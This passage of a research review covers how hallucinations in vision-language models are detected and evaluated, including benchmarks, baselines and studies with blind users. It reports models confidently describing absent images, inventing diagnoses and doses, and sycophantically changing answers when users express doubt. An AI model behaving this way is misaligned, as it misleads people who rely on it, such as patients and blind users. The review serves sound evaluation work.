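MHALO's annotation check looks much better than SHEEP's, but it was easier because the reviewers judged existing marks, while SHEEP's annotators had to find the errors themselves. Three of MHALO's authors reviewed 200 items and approved the marking in 95% of them, with an agreement of 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The scoring rules also differ. In an example from MHALO, a model lists "a cup, a spoon, and a plate", where "cup" and "plate" are wrong, and the detector marks only "a plate". MHALO's main measure accepts a mark that overlaps the true error by at least half, so the detector has one hit and one miss, for an F1 of 67%. HalluWord scores each word separately, so it would also count "a" as a false flag, which lowers F1 to 50%. Comparing 41% on MHALO with 70% on HalluWord therefore can't establish how much detectors have improved.

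### What the tests can show

Benchmarks are most useful for comparing detectors on the same answers under the same rules. The gap between token likelihood at 26% and OmniDetect at 70% is far too large to be caused by flaws in the labels, and an operator with access to both has little reason to choose token likelihood except that it takes little compute. Differences of a point or two between leading systems are much weaker evidence that one is better. Because base rates of hallucination differ between benchmarks and products, none of these scores gives the error rate of unflagged answers in a particular product.

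These tests also use answers from fairly weak VLMs. Five of the six in HalluWord have 3 to 7 billion parameters, and the largest in SHEEP has 27 billion. Stronger models make fewer errors, and the HalluWord results suggest that detectors would have a lower F1 on their answers.

Existing benchmarks cover few other kinds of input. Shi and colleagues list five benchmarks that locate hallucinations within an answer, including their own, and all five use still images. None can test whether a detector can catch errors about video or sound, such as events reported in reverse order or a doorbell that never rang. SHEEP's pictures are mostly of everyday things, some of them deliberately odd, such as a three-legged cat. MHALO adds geometry diagrams, but none of the three benchmarks was designed for medical scans. In Kontogeorgis and colleagues' study, automatic labels matched radiologists' judgements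 poorly. A hospital that wants a detector for X-ray reports would therefore need radiologists to label its own cases before it could tell whether a score of 70% on HalluWord predicts how well the detector would work for its patients.

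## Do models and detectors use the image?

Two systems in the SHROOM-Visions competition reached well over half of the best entry's score without receiving the images. Models can also answer questions about an image correctly without using it, and detectors can do well by exploiting patterns in a model's writing. These shortcuts stop working when the questions or the writing change, so an operator needs to know how much of a score depends on the image. One way to find out is to remove the image and measure how much the score changes.

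### Answers about images that nobody sent

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about pictures without attaching any. The questions covered 20 subjects, from chest X-rays to license plates. An answer counted as a mirage if GPT-5 judged that it neither mentioned the missing picture nor expressed any doubt. The models tested included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025. On average, the models confidently described details of the absent pictures more than 60% of the time. Newer models may do better, though the latest version of a model sometimes had a higher mirage rate than its predecessors.

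The answers were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas license plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The text around a question greatly affected the mirage rate. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. The companies' own chat interfaces produced fewer mirages than the programming interfaces (APIs) that other developers use, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" removed that advantage. An app built on an API may add both kinds of text automatically, so tests in the chat interface can make the app look safer than it is.

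Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without attaching any. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. Frequent diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Each prompt stated that one image was attached, so these results apply to software that tells the model an image is attached when none has arrived. Models can also invent healthy findings. GPT-5 reported clear lungs on an X-ray that did not exist, which could lead a doctor to overlook a real illness.

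If a blind user's photo of a medicine box fails to upload, an app may therefore state a dose as though it had read the label, and nothing in the answer would reveal the failure. The operator can prevent this without a detector by using ordinary code to check that the image has arrived before calling the model. Semantic entropy might catch some of the remaining cases, since Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses varied between attempts.

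### Benchmark accuracy without the images

A high benchmark score does not by itself show that a model uses the images. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the pictures or video frames. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without them. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was highest on the medical ones.

Random guessing could account for some of that accuracy. A model that answers 80% of yes/no questions correctly would still get 50% right by guessing, which is 62.5% of its original accuracy. The table compares two of the models with random guessing on three multiple-choice benchmarks, using Asadi and colleagues' published counts of correct answers.

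| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 20% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 20% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 20% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 20% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 25% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 25% |

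Both models did far better than chance without images, but the results are less dramatic than the headline, since Gemini 3 Pro kept only 47% to 55% of its accuracy when images were removed. The counts conflict with the paper's statement that accuracy without images always exceeded the gain from adding them. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32% without images and gained 37 percentage points with them.

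Much of the rest comes from the questions themselves. Their wording can favor one option, some diseases are more common than others, and public test questions can end up in training data. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is strong evidence that a model can do well on this test by learning patterns in its questions. It is not evidence that the model knows more about X-rays than the radiologists, who had not studied 100,000 questions from the same source.

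Benchmark designers often look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. This method underestimates how many such questions there are. GPT-5.1 scored lower when told to guess than when it received the same question with no mention of the missing image. On MMMU-Pro, it scored lower when told to guess in 23 of 30 subjects.

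Asadi and colleagues propose a filter, B-Clean, that removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. Applied to three benchmarks with three models, it removed 74% to 77% of each benchmark and changed the models' ranking on two. But the filter also discards good questions. If three models guessed independently among five options, it would remove about half the questions even if the text contained no clues. The remaining questions may be ones whose wording points to a wrong answer. GPT-5.1 scored below random guessing, at 15.4%, on what remained of MicroVQA. Asadi and colleagues therefore use B-Clean scores to compare the models used in the filtering, rather than as absolute measures.

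This does not show that models ignore images, and Asadi and colleagues do not claim that it does. But accuracy is a problem for release decisions because it mixes the ability to read an image with the ability to answer without it. Suppose two models each score 75% on an X-ray benchmark, and without the X-rays one falls to 30% and the other to 65%. The second model is the riskier choice for a hospital despite the equal scores, because the hospital's questions will not follow the benchmark's patterns, and the patients who most need a scan read properly are often those whose history suggests the wrong diagnosis.

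### Can internal states reveal a mirage?

A model given an image might also answer from the text alone, and the answer would look the same. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe could detect this from the internal states of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B.

Nobody can observe directly whether an answer came from the image, so they first created labels by running each question with and without its image. They labelled the answer given with the image as mirage-like if the run without it produced the same answer in similar words. They labelled the answer as sound if the run without the image produced an objection that no image was visible. They excluded most other cases.

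A probe could still learn to recognize topics or styles of question. To limit this, Ben-Levi and colleagues had a language model rephrase each question four times and looked for pairs in which one phrasing led to a mirage-like answer and another to a sound one. Both questions in a pair had the same meaning and came with the same image. They also trained a simple classifier on the words of the answers, to see how well the text alone could distinguish the two kinds of answer. The table shows accuracy for detectors trained on these pairs, where guessing gives 50%.

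| Model | What the detector reads | VQA-RAD | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis | Words of the answer | 62% | 58% | 67% |
| | Internal states, image present | 75% | 65% | 68% |
| | Difference between states with and without the image | 97% | 91% | 71% |
| Qwen | Words of the answer | 59% | 55% | 45% |
| | Internal states, image present | 72% | 58% | 57% |
| | Difference between states with and without the image | 96% | 79% | 76% |

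The probe that uses a single run is only modestly better than the word classifier, and on one benchmark it is barely better. The impressive results come from the probe that compares runs with and without the image. That probe has an advantage because the researchers also defined the labels by comparing those two runs. An operator who can run the model a second time without the image could compare the answers without using a probe.

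The labels are also uncertain, because a model may give the same answer twice by guessing correctly the first time and reading the image correctly the second. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are heuristic and their findings correlational.

They suggest that a model produces mirages either by answering from patterns in the text or by forming an internal representation of a picture that isn't there. As evidence, they point out that probes worked best on VQA-RAD, a set of short radiology questions whose wording gives little help with the answer. They measured this help in Ovis as the change in the log probability of the correct answer when the real question replaces "What is the answer?". The average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD. If they are right, rewriting benchmark questions would remove only the mirages that come from text patterns.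 This remains a hypothesis, and the probes did not improve when the researchers separated questions that people would need the image to answer from those they could answer without it.

### A word's position as a detector

A good detector of visual errors should depend on the image, but a detector can also score well by learning where in an answer a model tends to make mistakes.

Chen, Yang and colleagues at Princeton tested this in October 2026 with a detector that ignores both the picture and the meaning of the text. It scores each object in a description by how late the word first appears, treating later words as more suspect. They compared it with seven other detectors on six VLMs' descriptions of 5,000 photographs. Two of the seven, NLL and entropy, use token probabilities. A third, Contextual Lens, measures how closely a word's internal state resembles that of any image patch. The other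 four are SVAR, PAS, GLSim and Internal Confidence.

Using position alone gave an average AUROC of 79.7%. Only two of the seven detectors did better, SVAR at 81.3% and PAS at 81.2%. GLSim was just below position at 79.5%, and the other four also did worse than position. The table shows a difference between older and newer models that is not visible in these averages. A detector that guesses would have an average precision of 15% to 26% on these models.

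| VLM | AUROC, position | AUROC, best detector | Average precision, position | Average precision, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 83.2% | 83.4% (PAS) | 50.9% | 54.4% (GLSim) |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.4% | 84.0% (PAS) | 54.7% | 60.7% (GLSim) |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 88.5% | 89.1% (PAS) | 66.3% | 73.1% (Internal Confidence) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.9% | 79.3% (SVAR) | 37.2% | 50.5% (SVAR) |
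| InternVL2-8B | 77.0% | 81.0% (SVAR) | 37.0% | 48.1% (SVAR) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 72.2% | 80.2% (GLSim) | 27.2% | 40.5% (GLSim) |

On the three older models, no detector beats the position baseline by as much as one percentage point of AUROC. On the three newer models, the best detector beats it by four to eight points of AUROC and more than ten points of average precision. Internal signals therefore improve detection on recent models, provided that the operator picks the right method for each model. GLSim, for example, is the best detector on Gemma, but its AUROC on Qwen3-VL is only 64.7%, well below the baseline.

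An object's position in a photograph's description helps predict whether it is hallucinated because models usually start with large, obvious objects and move on to small ones, which they are more likely to get wrong. By then the model has also written more text, and the objects it has already mentioned may lead it to add others that are not there. One description by LLaVA-1.5-13B starts with a table and chairs in a converted garage and mentions a bowl, a cup, a bottle and a spoon only near the end. A detector that flags everything after the first few sentences will do well on such a description without checking the image.

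A detector that performs as well as word position may not rely on position, since both could be tracking real errors. To test this, Chen, Yang and colleagues changed the position while keeping everything else the same as far as possible. They took objects from the fifth sentence of a description or later, deleted all the earlier sentences and recalculated the scores. This moves the word to the front but also removes the meaning of the deleted sentences. In a second version, they replaced the earlier sentences with filler of similar length, such as a remark that the composition is balanced. This removes most of the meaning but keeps the word where it was. The difference between the two results shows how much of the change comes from position.

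With LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for about 98% of the fall in scores for PAS, 93% for SVAR, 67% for GLSim and 20% for Contextual Lens. Internal Confidence did not change, because it does not use the surrounding text. Token-probability scores moved the other way, indicating that the words were more suspect, perhaps because a word is less predictable without its context. Scores depended less on position in the newer models.

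The labels in this audit come from software that compares the nouns in a description with a list of objects that people marked in the photograph. If a description said that an empty park looks like a good place for people to relax, the software would count "people" as a hallucination. Chen, Yang and colleagues checked that such labeling errors did not account for their results, but the audit covers only objects in descriptions and did not test wrong attributes, short answers or trained probes.

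### Blank images and small objects

A more direct test replaces the photograph with a plain gray image and leaves the description unchanged. Without the photograph, the detector has no evidence of which described objects are real, so its performance should fall to chance if it depends on the image. If its performance stays about the same, it was relying on something other than the image.

With LLaVA-1.5-13B, SVAR and PAS lost almost none of their performance. NLL, entropy and Internal Confidence fell to chance or below, and GLSim and Contextual Lens fell to just above chance. SVAR and PAS also kept most of their performance with LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP. Among newer models, however, SVAR dropped with Qwen3-VL and Gemma, and PAS dropped with InternVL2. An operator can therefore pass or fail SVAR only for a particular model.

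Chen, Yang and colleagues also used the gray image to sort the hallucinations. If the model would still have named the object without the photograph, they attributed the error to language. On these errors, all five internal-signal methods beat the token-probability scores, by 12 to 24 points of average precision with LLaVA-1.5-13B. On errors that depended on the image, the internal-signal methods had no consistent advantage, and some did up to 11 points worse. A misread dose on a medicine box probably depends on the image, so the published advantage of internal signals may not extend to it.

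A detector can ignore the picture and still be useful, as long as the order of the description stays the same. To test a different order, Chen, Yang and colleagues asked the models to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first. A blind user might reasonably ask for this, since small things are easy to miss. The models then made errors much earlier in their descriptions. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers scored only objects that appeared in both the usual description and the new one.

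With LLaVA-1.5-13B, a single sentence in the prompt reduced SVAR and PAS, two of the strongest detectors, to near chance, behind Internal Confidence, GLSim and Contextual Lens. The photographs, model and detectors were unchanged. SVAR and PAS dropped less with the newer models. A validation test that used only the standard prompt would have missed these drops.

### Does attention to the image mean anything?

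Jiang and colleagues based SVAR on their finding that LLaVA-1.5-7B attends more to the image when it generates words for real objects than for invented ones. In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) examined the same layers of that model and found the reverse after accounting for position.

An illustrative example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 100 real and 100 invented objects receive the following average attention to the image.

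| | Early in the description | Late in the description | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 30% (80 words) | 10% (20 words) | 26% |
| Invented objects | 32% (20 words) | 12% (80 words) | 16% |

The invented objects get slightly more attention than real ones at both stages, but their overall average is much lower because most of them come late, when the model gives the image less attention whatever it is writing. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. In Zohrabi and colleagues' data from 5,000 photographs, invented objects received at least as much attention as real ones at most positions.

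Repetition also contributes to the gap in attention between real and invented objects. A model attends more to the image when it first mentions an object than when it mentions it again, and it repeats real objects more often than invented ones. When the researchers compared only first mentions at the same position, the gap nearly disappeared.

These findings affect how PAS should be described. Los Alamos National Laboratory presented it in June 2026 as a tool for trustworthiness. The case for PAS is substantial. It did well in Hoang-Xuan and colleagues' own tests and takes almost no compute to run. The Princeton team, which had no stake in the method, also found it among the best, within 0.1 points of SVAR on average and ahead of every other detector on the three older models. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues' explanation, that the model is continuing its own text, is also plausible.

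The audit is consistent with those scores but disputes what they mean. If nearly all of the change in PAS comes from position, and PAS still performs well without the image, then on LLaVA-1.5 it mostly measures how much text came before a word. That would justify telling a reviewer to check the end of a long description more carefully, but not telling a user that software has compared the description with the photograph. On newer models, the evidence against PAS is weaker, but its lead over other methods is also smaller.

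### Keeping position without leaning on it

Position does carry information, so a detector that discards it loses accuracy. HaloProbe, by Zohrabi and colleagues, uses position but keeps it separate from the internal signals. It trains one classifier on attention values from every head and layer and on measures of the model's confidence. The training examples are balanced so that, at any given position and number of repetitions, half the objects are real and half are invented. This classifier therefore can't use position to tell them apart and has to learn from the internal signals. A second, much simpler model uses only an object's position and repetition to estimate how likely it is to be real.

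If *f* is the first estimate that the object is real and *g* is the second, the combined probability is

p(real) = fg / [fg + (1 − f)(1 − g)]

Suppose the internal signals make an object look doubtful, with *f* at 0.3. The combined probability is 0.79 if the object appears early, where 90% of objects are real, and 0.39 if it appears late, where only 60% are. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore flag the object only if it appears late.

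On LLaVA-1.5-7B, HaloProbe reached an AUROC of 93.5%, compared with 90.2% for a classifier by Jiang and colleagues. Zohrabi and colleagues took the 90.2% from the earlier paper, which used a different random sample of photographs, so the gap is approximate. HaloProbe's accuracy was 90% and its F1 was 94.1%, but that F1 measures how well it identifies real objects, not invented ones. About 84% of the objects were real, so a detector that never flagged anything would have an F1 of about 91%. The published figures imply that HaloProbe catches about 60% of invented objects and that about three in four of its flags are correct. That gives a useful but much lower F1 of about 67% for finding hallucinations.

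HaloProbe's scores were good enough to improve descriptions. Zohrabi and colleagues marked the objects that HaloProbe flagged and had GPT-5 delete them. The share of descriptions with at least one invented object fell from 51.6% to 17.6% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 24.8% to 12.2% for the newer Qwen3-VL. The descriptions still covered the real objects about as well as before.

Much of this benefit came from position and repetition. Averaged over three ways of using the scores with LLaVA-1.5, 19.4% of descriptions still contained an invented object. Without position and repetition, the figure rose to 36.1%, while replacing the detailed attention values with coarse ones raised it only to 22.0%. The tests used photographs from the collection used in training and a standard prompt asking for a detailed description. If users ask for small objects first, the second model's estimates will be wrong and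 the operator will have to refit it on new labels, though the separation at least makes clear which part needs replacing.

Combining detectors also helps. Chen, Yang and colleagues used 5,000 further photographs to train a simple classifier on position and the scores of all seven detectors, adding the scores in groups. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, average precision was about 51% for position alone and 53% after adding SVAR and PAS. Adding GLSim and Contextual Lens raised it to 61%, then Internal Confidence raised it to 66%. With the two token-probability scores added as well, it reached 71%, compared with 54% for the best single detector.

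Token probabilities help in the last step, even though they are among the weakest detectors by themselves, because they tend to catch different errors from the others. The full combination was also the best on the other five models, although the contribution of each group varied. On Qwen3-VL and Gemma, for example, SVAR and PAS added more and token probabilities added less. However, combining the methods requires a trained classifier, which none of them needed separately, so the combination needs labelled examples and may fail on data unlike them.

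### When the data change

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) studies that risk in text-only models using RAGTruth, a dataset in which models write text from structured data, answer questions about a passage or summarize a document. People marked 86% of Llama-2-7B's data-to-text answers as hallucinated, compared with about half of its answers in the other two tasks.

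A rule that flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else had an AUROC of 71%. ReDeEP, a leading detector that uses the model's internal states, reached 73% to 75% in its two versions. Within single tasks, where recognizing the task doesn't help, one version of ReDeEP scored 40%, 64% and 58%. A simple probe could identify the data-to-text task perfectly from the model's internal states, so any detector trained on all three tasks together could learn the same shortcut.

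Detectors performed much worse on new data. A linear probe trained on RAGTruth had an AUROC of 80% on that dataset but 51% on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. None of the five detectors in that comparison exceeded 56% on SQuAD. Even ReDeEP, which has settings to tune but no trained classifier, fell from 62% to 50% on a third dataset when the researchers used settings chosen on RAGTruth.

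These results apply only partly to VLMs. The models were small and had no visual input, and moving from structured data to short passages may be a bigger change than moving between two sets of photographs. But trained probes for VLMs use the same kind of internal states, and HALP's six pooled benchmarks could allow the same shortcut. In the more encouraging HalluWord results, probes kept much of their performance on a new model, but the questions stayed the same. So a VLM probe could plausibly fail on an operator's data as badly as these detectors did, although neither study measured this.

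The same problem affects the choice of model. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) ranked 18 VLMs by their errors on yes/no questions about random objects, and again by how often they hallucinated objects that the scene suggested but did not contain. The two rankings were almost unrelated (correlation −0.15). An inspector checking for missing safety equipment would be asking about objects that the scene suggests. On test sets made up mostly of such questions, the model with the lowest error on POPE, a popular hallucination benchmark, trailed the best model by an average of 3 to 21 percentage points, depending on the photo collection.

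Their remedy is to measure how easily each model is misled. They erase an object from a photograph, leave its usual companions in place and ask whether it is there. They then subtract the model's error rate on an unrelated absent object in the same edited photograph, and call the result its reliance on the scene. For a single misleading feature, the predicted error in a new use is

predicted error = error on ordinary questions + reliance × share of new questions on which the feature misleads

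Which of two models has the lower predicted error can depend on how often the scene misleads. Suppose model A has an ordinary error of 10% and a reliance of 30 points, while model B has 15% and 5 points. If the scene misleads on one question in ten, A's predicted error is 13% and B's is 15.5%. If it misleads on half of them, A's is 25% and B's is 17.5%.

Mohammad and Younis fixed their predictions before testing on new photographs in which most questions were misleading. On two collections, the models their method chose had an average error of 18.8%, compared with 30.4% for models chosen by ordinary error. The method did not help on a third collection. It needs 650 to 1,200 labelled items from the new setting to estimate how often the scene is misleading, and it covers only yes/no questions about objects.

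Confidence was a poor basis for choosing a model in one test, where text pasted onto a photograph denied the presence of a visible object. Choosing the model with the most confident answers led to an error rate more than 40 percentage points above the best model's.

### Checks a buyer can ask for

A hospital or an app developer that buys a detector can ask the vendor for three results that published scores often omit.

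The easiest test is to compare the product with a baseline that uses only word position. The vendor already has the descriptions and the labels, so it only needs to rank the same words by where they first appear. Chen, Yang and colleagues recommend this baseline for every new detector. If the product's AUROC is 84% and the baseline's is 83%, the buyer is paying for something that a few lines of code could do almost as well. Position is of little use for one-line answers, such as a dose. For those, the vendor can use a baseline like the one Dubanowska and colleagues tried, which flags every question of the type that produces the most errors.

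The blank-image test takes somewhat more work. The vendor replaces each image with a gray one, keeps the answers and labels, and runs the detector again. If the detector separates good statements from bad ones about as well as before, it isn't using the image. A large drop shows only that the detector reacts to the image, and it may still misread small print. A harder version would swap in a photograph of a similar medicine box with a different dose, since a detector might notice that an image is blank and still miss a wrong number. The buyer can run a related test on the VLM itself by sending typical questions through the API with the app's real instructions but no image, and counting the confident answers.

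The third check tests the detector on data from the intended use, and no result on public photographs can replace it. The sample should include the images and prompts that users will send, with people labelling the answers, and the vendor should not have trained or tuned the detector on it. Each type of question should have its own score, because a pooled score can look good even when the detector works on none of them. Most of the work is in finding enough errors. If a detector catches 80 of 100 hallucinations, its true sensitivity could be from about 71% to 87%. If one answer in 20 contains a hallucination, finding those 100 means labelling about 2,000 answers, and the buyer will need a new sample whenever the model or the standard prompt changes.

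## Experiments and interviews with users

A detector that beats a word-position baseline, responds to the image and works on an operator's own data may still not help if users ignore its flags or stop checking unflagged text. Researchers have used interviews, diaries and controlled trials to study how people respond to warnings, but mostly with text and rarely with a real detector.

### How blind users check answers now

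Any warning would add to the checks that blind users already make. For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people in the United States who regularly used apps such as Seeing AI, which reads text and describes photographs. The participants tested apps on familiar things, where a mistake would do little harm. They also used their other senses, compared several apps or devices, and chose carefully when to involve a sighted person.

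*Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sakib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from interviews with six people. One scans the barcode on a can of beans and then checks whether the AI also describes beans. Another takes three or four photographs from different angles and believes the answer "bottle" if it comes up three times. A third asks the model whether it is sure that a shirt is red, and the model may then answer that it is maroon. A fourth stops using the AI for money or documents if it behaves oddly, and calls a human volunteer instead.

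Some of these checks are much better than others. Scanning a barcode does not depend on the model's reading of the picture, so it can expose a misreading that the model repeats every time. It cannot confirm a dose that a pharmacist printed on a separate label. Taking repeated photographs has the same weakness as semantic entropy, because a model that misreads the label the same way each time will pass. Asking the model whether it is sure is weaker still. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues point out that these models tend to agree with users, so a changed answer may only reflect the user's doubt.

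Checking also takes time, and human help can be slow or expensive, so people save checking for what matters. One of Sakib and colleagues' participants double-checks anything to do with medicine but does not care whether a can holds Coke or Pepsi. That rule is sensible but depends on knowing what the object is. Chen, Iyer and Pavel mention models mistaking a cleaning product for shampoo, and somebody who believes they are holding shampoo has little reason to check.

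Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about whether a confidence rating would save time. Some would use ratings to discard poor results quickly, while others expected the extra information to interrupt what they were doing.

When an answer is wrong, some users blame their own photograph. One participant in Sakib and colleagues' study called the problem "garbage in, garbage out" and blamed bad lighting and the wrong distance. Such users will often be right, since blind people's photographs are more likely to be blurred or badly framed. But a user who cannot see the photograph cannot tell whether it was bad or the model misread a good one, especially when the app sounds confident either way. People who blame themselves may keep retaking the picture when they should doubt the model, and may never report the error to the developer. Sakib and colleagues therefore want apps to flag poor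 input separately from uncertainty about the answer.

These interviews show that some users have such checking habits, but not how common the habits are or how many errors users catch this way. Both studies recruited participants through the National Federation of the Blind and required experience with AI tools. Beginners may check less or differently.

The diary study better reflects what people face day to day. In 92% of its 551 entries, the app's first description of the photograph contained no hallucination. But when participants then asked about text or graphics, 35% of the answers contained at least one. Participants gave one of the two lowest trust ratings in only 26 of 446 completed entries, or 6%. A good first description may have encouraged them to trust the less reliable answers that followed, although the study did not test this. The app had no warnings, so operators cannot learn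 from the diaries whether flags would have helped.

### Comparing nine descriptions of one image

Chen, Iyer and Pavel built a tool that automates the habit of comparing apps, and in 2025 they tested it with 15 blind and low-vision people who already used AI descriptions. Each person judged descriptions of nine images that the researchers had chosen for their difficulty. Some images were blurred or badly cropped, some were maps and charts that models read poorly, and some came with questions of taste, such as whether an outfit matched.

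Each participant saw three images in each of three conditions. In the first, they received one description. In the second, they received a list of nine, three each from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the third, software merged the nine into one text that gave the alternatives side by side ("a marble or glass or wood top") and added a summary of where the models agreed, where they disagreed and what only one of them mentioned. Participants had up to four minutes per image to point out anything incorrect, speculative or a matter of opinion. They then rated the reliability of the descriptions from 1 to 7.

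| | One description | List of nine | Merged text and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims reported as unreliable, per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Correct reports of false or speculative claims | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Mistaken reports of such claims | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants reported 4.9 times as many unreliable claims with the merged text and summary as with a single description. Their reports were also more often correct (88% compared with 78%), excluding opinions and irrelevant comments.

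The researchers counted reports, not the share of errors that participants found. Nine descriptions contain more errors than one, so the 4.9-fold rise in reports does not show that participants were more sensitive to errors. If the single description contained two errors and the nine contained ten in total, participants would have reported about a quarter of the errors in both conditions.

Even so, the reasons participants gave suggest a benefit from seeing several descriptions. With a single description, they had little evidence to judge by. Missing detail prompted 13 of their 24 reports, and hedging words such as "appears to be" prompted another five. One participant judged the description of a chart very reliable because it contained no such words, although it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors. With several descriptions, disagreement prompted almost every report,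 97 of 101 for the list and 112 of 118 for the merged text. Disagreement between models is a much better guide to error than the presence or absence of hedging.

Participants rated each image's descriptions as a whole, so it is unclear whether their trust in correct claims also fell. The fall in perceived reliability from 5.78 to 3.93 may have been appropriate for such difficult images, or it may have extended to claims that deserved trust. The mistaken reports suggest that it sometimes did. One participant doubted a map's reference to Romania, which was correct, because only some of the models had mentioned it. To settle the question, researchers would need to include easy images with accurate descriptions and measure how often people still accepted those descriptions.

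The setting also differed from ordinary use. Participants were told to look for faults and did not have to act on the answers, whereas someone with a medicine box mainly wants to know the dose. Reading the list also takes effort because a screen reader goes through text in order, and 13 of the 15 participants said the list gave them too much to process. Eleven ranked the summary first, which suggests that people would use it, but the experiment did not measure whether they would make better decisions with it.

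### When the models agree

One participant said that the list of agreements made her feel "pretty secure" because it indicated high confidence. Agreement between models deserves some weight, but less if they tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose three models each misread 10% of medicine labels. If their errors were independent, all three would misread the same label about once in 1,000 labels. But if glare caused three of those ten percentage points and affected all three models on the same labels, they would all be wrong on at least 30 labels in 1,000. If the glare also led them to report the same wrong digit, the summary would list the wrong dose under "Agreements". A user who had learned to look for disagreements would then have less reason to check that dose than a dose reported by a single model.

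Counting descriptions can exaggerate agreement further. In one of the tool's displays, a detail found in five of the nine descriptions is labeled 56%, but each model wrote three of them and probably repeats many of its own errors. The default display is better because it shows which model produced each version.

Agreement also covers only what the descriptions mention. In *Beyond Being Accurate* (Kim, Oskiper and colleagues, 2026), sighted researchers played an AI assistant and described 3D models to ten blind and low-vision people from prepared scripts. The participants formed a fair general impression of each object but could not properly specify changes to it, because they did not know about features they had not thought to ask about, and flagging false statements would not have revealed those features.

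### Disclaimers, highlights and implicit answers

Interviews and small experiments cannot measure over-reliance and under-reliance precisely. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) ran a randomized trial with 400 people recruited online. Each person answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two photographed jars, first alone and then again after reading advice from GPT-4o. The researchers chose the advice so that much of it was wrong.

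One group saw plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a disclaimer that asked them to verify it. A third saw uncertain words highlighted in red or pink. A fourth saw advice that gave the reasoning but left out the answer, so participants had to work it out, for example by doing the last step of the calculation in the jar task.

In the table, over-reliance is the share of bad advice that people followed, and under-reliance is the share of good advice that they did not follow. The table leaves out cases where the advice matched a person's first answer. For the jars, following the advice means moving one's answer more than halfway towards it.

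| Task | Error | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions | Over-reliance | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| | Under-reliance | 34% | 29% | 48% | 42% |
| Beans in photographs | Over-reliance | 61% | 53% | 58% | 45% |
| | Under-reliance | 20% | 26% | 20% | 55% |

On the logic questions, highlighting and implicit answers clearly reduced over-reliance. Under-reliance seemed to rise, but the increases could be due to chance. The disclaimer was the only warning that significantly improved the balance between following good and bad advice.

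This advantage did not carry over to the photographs, where the disclaimer's effects were small enough to be due to chance. Implicit answers again reduced over-reliance, but people also ignored much more of the good advice. At the halfway threshold, this under-reliance rose from 20% to 55%. Bo and colleagues report that the increase was not statistically significant, which is surprising given its size. When they counted any movement towards the advice as following it, under-reliance rose from 9% to 33%, which was clearly significant. Many people apparently preferred to keep their first guess rather than finish the calculation.

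Highlighting is the condition closest to a hallucination detector. The software marked words in pink if GPT-4o had given them a probability below about 61%, and in red if the probability was below about 37%. This amounts to applying two thresholds to the token-probability score (NLL), one of the weakest detectors on benchmarks. For the jars, highlighting barely changed over-reliance or under-reliance. When Bo and colleagues counted only almost complete adoption of the advice as reliance, highlighting raised under-reliance from 53% to 70%, so the colors made people hesitate over good estimates. A better detector might help more. The researchers also adjusted some highlights and much of the advice by hand, so the trial does not fully represent a detector in actual use.

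None of the warnings significantly improved final accuracy. On the logic questions, accuracy across all groups rose from 36% to 46% with advice, but would have reached 62% if people had always chosen the better of their own answer and the advice. The average error on the jars was 46% before the advice and 47% after it, although the best choices would have cut it to 29%. On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more when they made the wrong decision about the advice than when they made the right one.

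The trial is good evidence of how warnings change the decisions of people who already have an opinion. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that answering first may make people think harder. But a blind user who asks about a dose often has no first answer, and cannot look at the picture to judge whether the advice is plausible.

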